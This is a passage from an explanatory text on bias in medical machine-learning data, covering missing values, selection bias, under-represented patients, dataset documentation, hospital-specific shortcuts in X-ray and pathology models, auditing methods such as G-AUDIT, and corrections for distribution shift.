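In real records, missing values often carry information about the patient, which statisticians call informative missingness. For example, doctors order a lactate test mostly for patients who look ill. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, doctors test 200, and 60 of them develop sepsis. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 develop it. The risk is 30% for tested patients and 5% for untested patients, even before anyone has seen a result.

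The usual ways of handling the gap all have drawbacks. If developers delete the untested patients, the model learns from a group with three times the true share of sepsis. If they fill the gaps with the average measured value, they assign 800 mostly healthy patients the lactate level of sick ones. Adding an input for whether a doctor ordered the test keeps the information, but it also brings in the clinician's suspicion, which made the Epic Sepsis Model look better than it was. This input also ties the model to current testing habits. If the hospital started testing everyone on arrival, a model that relied on this input alone would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 30% and predict 300 cases where 100 occur.

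Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other data, so that the analysis reflects the uncertainty about the missing value. In its standard form, it assumes that the recorded data explain why a value is missing. That assumption fails if a doctor ordered a test because the patient looked grey and nobody recorded that. Whatever method the developers choose, the software on the ward must be able to apply it to one patient at a time.

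Nijman, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Missing data is poorly handled and reported in prediction model studies using machine learning*, warn that the usual handling of missing data probably biases both the models and the estimates of their accuracy. A later systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, rates 89.9% of model evaluations at high risk of bias and lists poor handling of missing data, overfitting and a lack of external validation among the main reasons.

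### From the source population to the dataset

Developers exclude patients whenever they apply a rule about who qualifies, and a table of counts shows at which step. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) built models to recognise new obesity in children from their earlier diagnoses. They started with children from the Philadelphia area who had become obese, each matched with a child of healthy weight.

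| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs from an earlier study | 49,694 |
| Both children have the required BMI measurements at two visits | 4,843 |
| Both children have insurance information | 4,777 |

More than nine in ten pairs were excluded, almost all because of the BMI rule. Among children with obesity, 15,522 met the rule, as did 31,366 of those without, but a pair was kept only if both children qualified. The rule helps identify new obesity, which requires an earlier, lower measurement, but it may also favour children who see a doctor regularly or whose doctor was already watching their weight. Comparing the age, race and insurance of the children kept with those of the children dropped would show part of any such difference.

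Another useful check is whether the reported exclusions account for the drop in sample size. Campbell and colleagues report that 45 children of healthy weight and seven with obesity lacked insurance information. Excluding them would remove at most 52 pairs, but the total falls by 66. The discrepancy is too small to matter here, but a larger one could be due to an unreported exclusion.

Health records are already a selected sample because they cover only people who seek care. Suppose that 10,000 people have a persistent cough and that 200 of them have a certain lung disease. If 160 of the people with the disease see a doctor, but only 980 of the other 9,800 do, the clinic's records will contain 160 cases among 1,140 patients. That is a risk of 14%, compared with 2% among everyone with the cough. The 14% figure is right for patients at the clinic but seven times too high for a phone app that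 anyone with a cough can use.

In symbols, let *S* = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset. The model learns

P(Y | X, S = 1)

and the app needs P(Y | X). The two are equal if, among people with the same inputs *X*, entry into the dataset has nothing to do with the outcome *Y*. A dataset with few old people can therefore still give correct risks for them, although with more random error. In the cough example, everyone has the same input, and the disease itself made people more likely to attend, so the risks are wrong at any sample size.

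Much of the public data comes from single academic hospitals. The 100 highly cited studies that Ramadan and colleagues checked for late diagnosis codes all used databases from one Boston hospital. Such hospitals receive complicated cases from elsewhere, employ more specialists and order different tests than small district hospitals do. Each also serves one region, with its own mix of incomes, ethnic groups and diseases.

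Formal trials also leave people out. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* covers a study of trials of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant patients. Almost all the trials excluded children, and many excluded people who did not speak English.

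### Under-represented patients

Developers need to know who is in a dataset to compare it with the target population, but this information is often unpublished. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America cites a finding that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a review of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021, in which only 4% of the public summaries gave the demographics of study participants.

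In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed published tests of radiology software on the market and found that results for separate demographic groups had not become more common. For products that detect tuberculosis, 67% of the reported datasets were at risk of being too small for an analysis by sex, according to AlphaGalileo's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*.

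Walston and colleagues judged size with the Wilson confidence interval, which gives the range of true proportions compatible with a result. For an observed proportion *p* among *n* patients, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model detects tuberculosis in 18 of 20 women who have it, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The width of the interval depends on how many women in the test data have the disease, and that number can be tiny even in a large dataset. If a minority makes up 2% of the invented sepsis model's 4,000 test admissions, it accounts for 80 admissions, of which about eight involve sepsis. That is too few to tell a good model from a poor one.

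In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) measured how under-representation affects accuracy. They trained chest X-ray models on datasets ranging from all men to all women and tested each model on both sexes. Average performance fell for whichever sex was under-represented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance on it was lower than after training on equal numbers of men and women.

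Models can also perform better for groups that are a minority in the training data. The children in the final obesity dataset were 60% White and 25% Black, and about a third had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Yet the models tended to perform better for Black children and for those on Medicaid. In the two best models, the AUROC was 0.78 overall and ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 across groups. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the diagnoses most closely linked to obesity were more common among the children for whom the models did better. A group's share of the training data is therefore a reason to measure accuracy for that group, but accuracy cannot be inferred from the share alone.

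Skin disease is a particular worry because the same condition can look different on light and dark skin. King's Health Partners (2026) warns that patients with darker skin could receive less reliable diagnoses. It describes a project in which European universities and African collaborators are developing an app for front-line health workers to use for neglected tropical skin diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. Age can matter too, because children's chest X-rays differ from adults' in more than size, and a model trained only on adults cannot learn those differences.

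### Documenting a dataset

Much of this checking would be easier if every dataset came with a proper description. STANDING Together, an international consensus project, published 29 recommendations for such descriptions and for the use of health datasets in December 2024. Eighteen are for people who create or publish the datasets, who should explain in plain language where the data came from, why they were collected, which groups are present or missing, how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity, what data are missing, and which biases they know about. The other 11 are for people who use the data, who should identify in advance the groups that their model might harm, report its performance for each, and state what they did about any shortcomings. Even a dataset that is not diverse, such as one from a single clinic, can comply if its limits are clear enough for others to judge whether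 it suits their patients.

Documentation also has to stay attached to the data. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. Its creators released it without a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset's origin and contents. Some of them later helped to write one, but the original dataset does not link to it. Other researchers have since found errors and biases in public image sets, and these findings are just as easy to miss. The paper proposes a "living review" that connects each dataset to later discoveries about it. The first version covers 16 datasets and 24 pieces of evidence. It depends on volunteers and does not yet check the quality of what they add.

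More detail can also put privacy at risk, because age, ethnicity, hospital and a rare diagnosis may together identify a patient. Publishers can make each group's totals public and restrict access to individual records.

Voluntary standards would not have stopped the Kaggle studies. A reporting guideline was available, but their authors supplied about 7% of the provenance information it lists. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require this information. Dominy outlines a stricter system in which an outside body certifies each dataset, a registry stores it with blockchain protection, and journals refuse papers whose datasets lack a certificate. Certification would be the main safeguard, because a blockchain can reveal that someone altered a table after registration but not that someone invented it beforehand.

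### Larger, broader or local data

A larger dataset reduces random error and contains more patients from rare groups, provided that the source includes them. With ten times as many sepsis admissions, the test set would contain about 80 septic patients from the 2% minority instead of eight. More rows from the same source cannot add patients who never go there, and they don't solve the problem of invented patients. The diabetes table was appealing partly because it had 100,000 rows, but its size was not evidence of its quality.

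Developers often merge several small datasets to get a larger one, but merging can introduce new problems. The sources may overlap, so that the same patient appears twice under different numbers. If most of the sick patients come from one source and most of the healthy ones from another, the model can learn to recognise the source rather than the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset does not guarantee a better model. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that even foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large datasets before developers adapt them to particular tasks, show biases between groups of patients.

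A dataset can be large without being broad. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, one speaker, Willemink, called for data from as many hospitals, equipment makers and populations as possible, as "the only way to build something that works for everyone" (AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*). A broad sample includes patients and equipment rarely found at a single hospital, but it does not ensure that the model suits any particular hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures vary from place to place and change over time, so performance will vary too.

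Local data match the intended patients, equipment and recording habits. But they include fewer cases, especially in rare groups, and a model trained on them can reproduce the peculiarities and unfairness of local care. The hospital group that trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model used about 250,000 encounters, more than a small hospital could collect in years. Most hospitals would do better to start with a model developed on broad, well-documented data and use their own records to test it and correct its risk estimates. Training from scratch on local data makes sense mainly where there are enough local cases, or where no broad dataset includes the intended patients.

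## Finding and removing shortcuts

A model trained on merged data may recognise the hospital instead of the disease, for example by the lettering that one radiology department puts on its X-rays. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the dataset but has no reliable link to the disease. Shortcuts often start as batch effects, which are systematic differences between groups of samples caused by how people collected or processed them. A batch effect becomes a shortcut when the groups also differ in how common the disease is.

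### Why training rewards shortcuts

An invented dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A shadow on the lung appears in 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. A metal marker appears on 95% of the pneumonia X-rays and 5% of the others, because the hospital that uses it supplied most of the pneumonia cases. For each set of features, the table shows the lowest average squared loss a model can reach on this dataset and the same model's loss at a new hospital that puts the marker on half of all X-rays regardless of diagnosis.

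| Features used | Loss on this dataset | Loss at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None (a risk of 50% for everyone) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shadow | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Marker | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Shadow and marker | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Training minimises loss on the dataset, so it favours the model in the bottom row. That model assigns a risk of 30% to a patient with a shadow but no marker, and 81% to a patient with clear lungs and a marker. These figures assume that the marker and the shadow are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. The model does worse at the new hospital than one that doesn't use the X-ray. The marker is also easier to learn than the shadow, since it looks much the same on every image, while shadows vary in size, shape and position.

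A randomly chosen test set will not reveal that the model relies on the marker. The marker matches the diagnosis in about 95% of the test images too, so relying on it raises the model's score.

### Pneumonia and hospital identity

The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans, taken at the bedside of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling was also more liberal, since a case counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

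The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. These are the AUROCs on held-back patients:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled AUROC is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

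A network can apply this rule only if it can tell where an X-ray came from, which proved easy. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

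Zech and colleagues tested whether hospital identity affects the diagnosis by building five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
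| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on patients from the same two hospitals. In Indiana, the balanced model had the highest score, and the two models trained with more pneumonia at Mount Sinai had the lowest. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap. The pattern on the pooled test from the two hospitals is much clearer and is enough to show that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

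Training on a single hospital would not have solved the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting it.

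### Covid-19 X-rays and the children's pneumonia experiment

In the first months of the covid-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 covid-19 images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 older images from the NIH. The positive and negative images in their second dataset also came from separate collections, but all were from the same region of Spain, which made shortcuts seem less likely.

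Models trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second dataset. Models trained on the second had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out images from the second and 0.70 on the first (DeGrave and colleagues). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the first group of models lost about half of their apparent skill when tested on the other dataset. Simpler models lost as much, and so did models tested only on covid-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

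The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, often highlighted text markers, image corners and the position of the shoulders. To confirm that the markers affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative patient's predicted risk of covid-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The positive patient's fell only from almost 100% to 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the model used. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

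Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, deliberately created an even more extreme batch effect. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using 3,883 X-rays of children with pneumonia and 8,851 normal X-rays of adults. In development, the model had an F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and PPV) of 98.7%. But it classified only 3.86% of 1,349 X-rays of healthy children correctly, because it had learned to recognise children. The experiment was artificial, but Maleki and colleagues cite a review which found that some covid-19 studies had used the reverse arrangement, with healthy children and infected adults.

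### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories differ in their dyes and scanners. Many recent models for this work start from a foundation model, which turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train a small classifier on these embeddings. Any information in the embeddings about which hospital a slide came from is therefore available to every classifier that uses them.

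de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

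where both counts are totals over all patches. A value below 1 means that similarity depends more on the centre than on the cancer. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. With embeddings from a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre correctly for 99.3% of patches but the cancer type for only 83%.

The signature also caused diagnostic errors. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the label of the patches most similar to it. When it got the cancer type wrong, they checked which centre the misleading patches came from. If the centre were irrelevant, 20% would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches did.

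### Testing for shortcuts

The easiest test for a shortcut is to predict the label without the part of the data that should contain the disease. Developers can black out the lungs in every X-ray, train a model on what remains and check whether it beats chance. They can also use the hospital's name as the only input. On the pooled pneumonia data, this gave an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.931 for the model that used the images. The background may predict the label for legitimate reasons, because the edge of an X-ray can show a relevant feature such as frailty. Blacking out the lungs can also miss shortcuts inside them, such as a scanner's characteristic contrast.

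Another test is to predict the site from the patient's data, as Zech and de Jong did. Accurate prediction suggests that the data contain a site signature, but does not show that the diagnostic model uses it. If the sites treat different diseases, the network could predict the site from signs of the disease, even without a site signature. Comparing sites among patients with the same diagnosis removes this ambiguity.

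The most direct evidence of a shortcut comes from testing the model on data without the suspected link, such as X-rays of healthy children for a model that associates children with pneumonia. When no such images are available, researchers can edit existing ones, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the text markers. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a method that uses a generative model to change the patient's apparent race or sex in an image while preserving the clinical content, and then checks whether the prediction changes. The generative model may also alter signs of disease, which would make the test unreliable.

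The link between a shortcut and the disease can persist in an external dataset. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well in images from new hospitals. If covid-19 is more common in men at both the original and the new hospitals, a model that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy. They concluded that shortcuts probably accounted for part of the AUROC of 0.76 on external data.

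Detection methods can also report shortcuts that don't exist. *SHORTKIT-ML* presents a toolkit that searches embeddings for shortcuts, and tests its methods on data that contains none. With embeddings of 512 numbers, a modest size, five of the methods reported a shortcut every time. A positive result from such a method is weak evidence unless the method finds no shortcut when the site labels are shuffled at random.

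### The recruitment-wave audit

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) applied the within-diagnosis test to a public dataset for diagnosing Parkinson's disease from blood. The dataset contains gene activity measurements from 22,277 probes for 40 patients and 19 controls without the disease. It does not record which samples were collected or processed together, so the researchers used enrolment codes in the names of the raw data files to divide the samples into two recruitment waves.

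| Wave | Patients with Parkinson's | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that include both patients and controls | 18 | 18 |
| Codes that include only one of the two | 22 | 1 |

The second wave consists almost entirely of patients, so the wave alone predicts Parkinson's with an AUROC of 0.75. This follows from the table, where the wave ranks 396 of the 760 patient–control pairs correctly, with 346 ties. In the full dataset, gene activity predicted the wave with an AUROC of 0.855, but this result is ambiguous because a model that detects Parkinson's would also predict the wave fairly well.

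The researchers therefore repeated the test among the 40 patients alone, who all have Parkinson's, so diagnosis could not help predict the wave. The AUROC rose to 0.906, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.759 to 1. When the researchers shuffled the wave labels 100 times, the average AUROC was 0.515, and 95% of the results were below about 0.70. The two waves therefore differ in some way other than diagnosis. The cause could be technical, such as how the blood was handled, or the waves could include different kinds of patients.

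The model's ability to diagnose Parkinson's could have come from this difference. Within the first wave, which has 18 patients and 18 controls, knowing the wave doesn't help with diagnosis. The diagnostic AUROC there was 0.838, almost the same as the 0.844 for the full dataset. This is encouraging, but with 36 people the confidence interval runs from 0.626 to 1, so the test could have missed a large drop in performance. The first wave also combines several enrolment codes, so smaller batch effects could remain within it.

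The audit also affects the biological conclusions. Three of the 19 probes that the models selected most consistently were among the 50 that best separated the waves within patients. One of the three measures KAT6A, a gene that fits an existing theory about Parkinson's. The gene's role needs checking in a dataset without the wave difference.

### G-AUDIT

The recruitment-wave audit began with a suspicion about one attribute. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for screening all the recorded attributes of a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model could infer the attribute from its inputs. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, a clinic's name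 may predict cancer perfectly, but a model that sees only images cannot use it if nothing in the images reveals the clinic.

For an attribute *A* and a label *Y*, utility is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the patients have the disease, H(Y) is 1 bit. The metal marker in the invented X-ray dataset, which matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, so its utility is 0.71. An attribute that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time would have a utility of only 0.05. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the number of categories, since attributes with many categories appear informative by chance.

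To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a model to predict the attribute from the inputs *X* (the image, text or table). Cross-validation ensures that each prediction Â is for a patient outside that model's training data. Detectability is MI(A; Â). If the disease affects the inputs, as pneumonia affects an X-ray, G-AUDIT trains a separate model for each diagnosis, for the same reason that Datta and Miranda Soberanis looked only at patients. If the inputs affect the outcome, as blood pressure affects survival, separating patients by outcome can create false associations. Among people who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the population. G-AUDIT therefore keeps all patients together here.

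Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a well-known collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

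The top three attributes have nothing to do with skin. They probably reflect the camera or the clinic, and they remained detectable even though the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. The zero for skin colour means only that it did not predict malignancy in this dataset, so a model's accuracy could still differ between light and dark skin.

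In doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for instance, appears as a negative number, which a model can easily detect.

The researchers estimated how much an attribute with a utility as low as 0.05 could harm a diagnostic model. They added an artificial, fully detectable attribute with that utility to the data and trained a model. They then tested the model on data in which the attribute always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In the skin dataset, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the link between an attribute and a diagnosis seldom reverses completely in real hospitals. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that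 this version reliably found artificial marks that people could hardly see.

G-AUDIT can only test attributes that someone has recorded. It would have missed the recruitment waves, which were hidden in file names. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature, because a real cause of the disease can have high utility and high detectability too.

### When a site or demographic signal is legitimate

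Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which signals to remove. Age is usually a legitimate input to a model for skin cancer, because the risk rises with age almost everywhere. In the children's pneumonia experiment, age predicted the label only because of how the researchers had assembled the images. Keeping a signal is easier to justify if it comes from the disease or the patients and is likely to persist wherever the model will be used.

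A hospital's identity can meet this standard within limits. Mount Sinai's inpatients probably did have more pneumonia than the NIH's patients, and a model for use at only those two hospitals could use this difference to estimate risk. Entering the hospital as an explicit input, which staff can see and update, would be safer than letting a network infer it from a metal token. But the hospital's identity would not help a doctor decide which patient on a ward to examine first, because they are all at the same hospital. The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, compared with 0.802 for the model trained on Mount Sinai alone.

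Some signals are reliable but clinically useless. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest tube. The tube is visible on X-rays, so a model can score well at any hospital by detecting it. Such a model would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A stable link between race and an outcome can also be a poor guide if it reflects unequal access to care, as in the algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for illness.

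### Better collection and balanced sampling

The surest way to remove a shortcut is to collect data in which it does not predict the label. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek said that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. They also recommended collecting data with the model's purpose in mind and asking clinicians in advance what else might distinguish the groups. Janizek said that better data had "a very sizable impact", whereas changing the type of network made little difference. Their Spanish dataset shows that using data from a single region is not enough if the cases and controls come from separate collections.

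If the data already exist, developers can choose a subset in which the condition is equally common at every site. Zech and colleagues' five training sets are a controlled test of this approach. Balancing reduced the AUROC on the pooled test to 0.739, but the model scored almost the same in Indiana (0.732), so the internal result had become a good estimate of performance elsewhere. However, developers must discard many patients to balance the data. Balancing also changes the prevalence in the training data, so the model's risk estimates must be corrected afterwards. It only deals with the attributes that developers balance. Equal numbers of cases from two hospitals will not help if the cases at both were scanned in bed and the controls standing up.

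### Group-robust and adversarial training

Developers can instead keep all the data and change what training tries to achieve. Plain training minimises the average loss over all patients. Group-robust training divides the patients into groups *G* and minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

minimise over f: max over g of E[L(Y, f(X)) | G = g]

In the invented X-ray dataset, the groups would be the four combinations of diagnosis and marker. Only 50 of the 1,000 patients are exceptions to the marker rule (25 with pneumonia but no marker, and 25 with a marker but no pneumonia), so they hardly affect the average loss, but they do affect the maximum across groups. The worst-group loss is 0.69 for the model that uses both features and 0.14 for the model that uses only the shadow, so minimising the maximum favours the shadow-only model. The method requires someone to have recorded the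 groups, and a large network can memorise the 25 patients in each small group.

Adversarial training tries to remove the site signature from inside the network. One part of the network, φ, turns the image into an embedding. A second part, *h*, predicts the diagnosis from the embedding, and a third, *d*, tries to name the site *S*. Developers train them together on

minimise over φ and h, maximise over d: L(Y, h(φ(X))) − λ L(S, d(φ(X)))

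The third part gets better at identifying the hospital, while φ changes the embedding to make that harder without losing the information needed for diagnosis. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the hospital. If training succeeds, the embedding contains little that could identify the hospital.

Training an embedding to hide the site fails when the site determines the diagnosis. In the first covid-19 dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so an embedding that hid the source would also hide the disease. DeGrave and colleagues rule out such methods for such data. Group-robust training fails too, because two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis would have no images. When the link is weaker, as in the original pneumonia data, hiding the site still removes some real evidence of disease. Developers can limit this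 loss by hiding the site only among patients with the same diagnosis.

These methods have often brought little benefit in comparisons. *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023), found that methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over plain training, on either familiar or new data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), correcting for demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models with the best balance of accuracy and fairness there were often no longer the best at new sites. Developers who choose between methods using only their own hospital's data may therefore pick the wrong one. In the same study, models whose embeddings contained less demographic information tended to be fairer at the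 new sites. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* adds that a lack of balanced medical datasets makes it hard to compare the methods.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation adjusts the data themselves so that samples from different sites look alike. For tissue slides, stain normalisation shifts the colours of every image towards a common standard. For measurements such as gene activity, batch correction typically subtracts each site's average and rescales the spread:

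x′ = (x − mean of the site) / (standard deviation of the site)

A widely used method called ComBat refines this by making more cautious estimates for small batches.

The subtraction can also remove some of the signal of disease. Suppose a protein averages 14 units in sick patients and 10 in healthy ones, and two hospitals of equal size measure it identically. At the first, 90% of patients are sick, so the hospital's average is 13.6. At the second, 10% are sick, so the average is 10.4. After each hospital subtracts its own average, sick patients at the first average 0.4 and healthy patients at the second average −0.4. Across both hospitals, the average difference between sick and healthy patients shrinks from 4 units to 1.44, even though there was no batch effect to correct.

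ComBat can preserve the difference between sick and healthy patients if developers give it the diagnoses, but then the correction uses the labels. Developers must fit it on the training patients alone, or the corrected data will leak the test patients' labels. Datta and Miranda Soberanis left batch correction out of their study partly for this reason, and partly because they had only inferred the batches from file names. A new hospital also needs enough patients of its own to estimate an average before it can use the model.

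Harmonisation has only partly helped pathology models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models, none of which was fully robust to differences between medical centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another.

A newer approach is to retrain the foundation model so that its embeddings depend less on the laboratory. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on a newer benchmark, whose values are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81. In one of the benchmark's datasets, Phikon-v2's original embeddings clustered by medical centre,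 regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. After retraining, they clustered largely by whether cancer was present, although the model had not seen any of the dataset's five centres during retraining.

Retraining did not reduce the models' accuracy. On 63 tasks such as grading tumours and predicting survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. However, Filiot and colleagues work for the company that developed the method. The robustness index also describes how embeddings are arranged, not how many diagnoses a classifier gets wrong at a new hospital. One of the ten models, the original Phikon, still had an index of only 0.63 after retraining. A laboratory that adopts a retrained model should still check whether errors on its own slides depend on the scanner or stain.

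## Matching the data's statistics to the patients

A model that uses no shortcuts can still misjudge patients' risks if it learned from a different mix of people. The patients at its training hospital may have been older, more likely to have the disease or more severely ill, or their doctors may have diagnosed the disease differently. Simple arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but correcting for the wrong one makes the predictions worse.

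### Three kinds of distribution shift

If *x* stands for a patient's inputs and *y* for the label, their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

A distribution shift is a difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. Its name depends on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model of stroke risk is trained in a town with many smokers and used in one with few, and smoking is equally dangerous in both. In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. More patients with a cough have flu in winter than in summer, but flu causes the same symptoms all year. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a new drug halves the deaths from a disease, the same test results on admission imply a lower risk of death than before.

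P(y | x) also changes in prevalence shift. For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu in winter. But developers can calculate this change, because the new prevalence fully determines it.

### How the direction of cause decides the correction

Covariate shift and prevalence shift can both make a disease rarer at a new site, so developers cannot tell them apart by counting cases. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, argue that developers should first work out whether the inputs cause the label (a causal task) or the label causes the inputs (an anticausal task).

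Smoking causes strokes, so predicting strokes from smoking is a causal task. Suppose the risk is 10% for smokers and 2% for everyone else, and half the people in the training data smoke. The overall risk is then 6%. In a town where one person in eight smokes, it is 3%, but the model's predictions of 10% and 2% are still right for each person. A developer who noticed that strokes were half as common and scaled the predictions down to match would give smokers a risk of about 5%, half the true figure.

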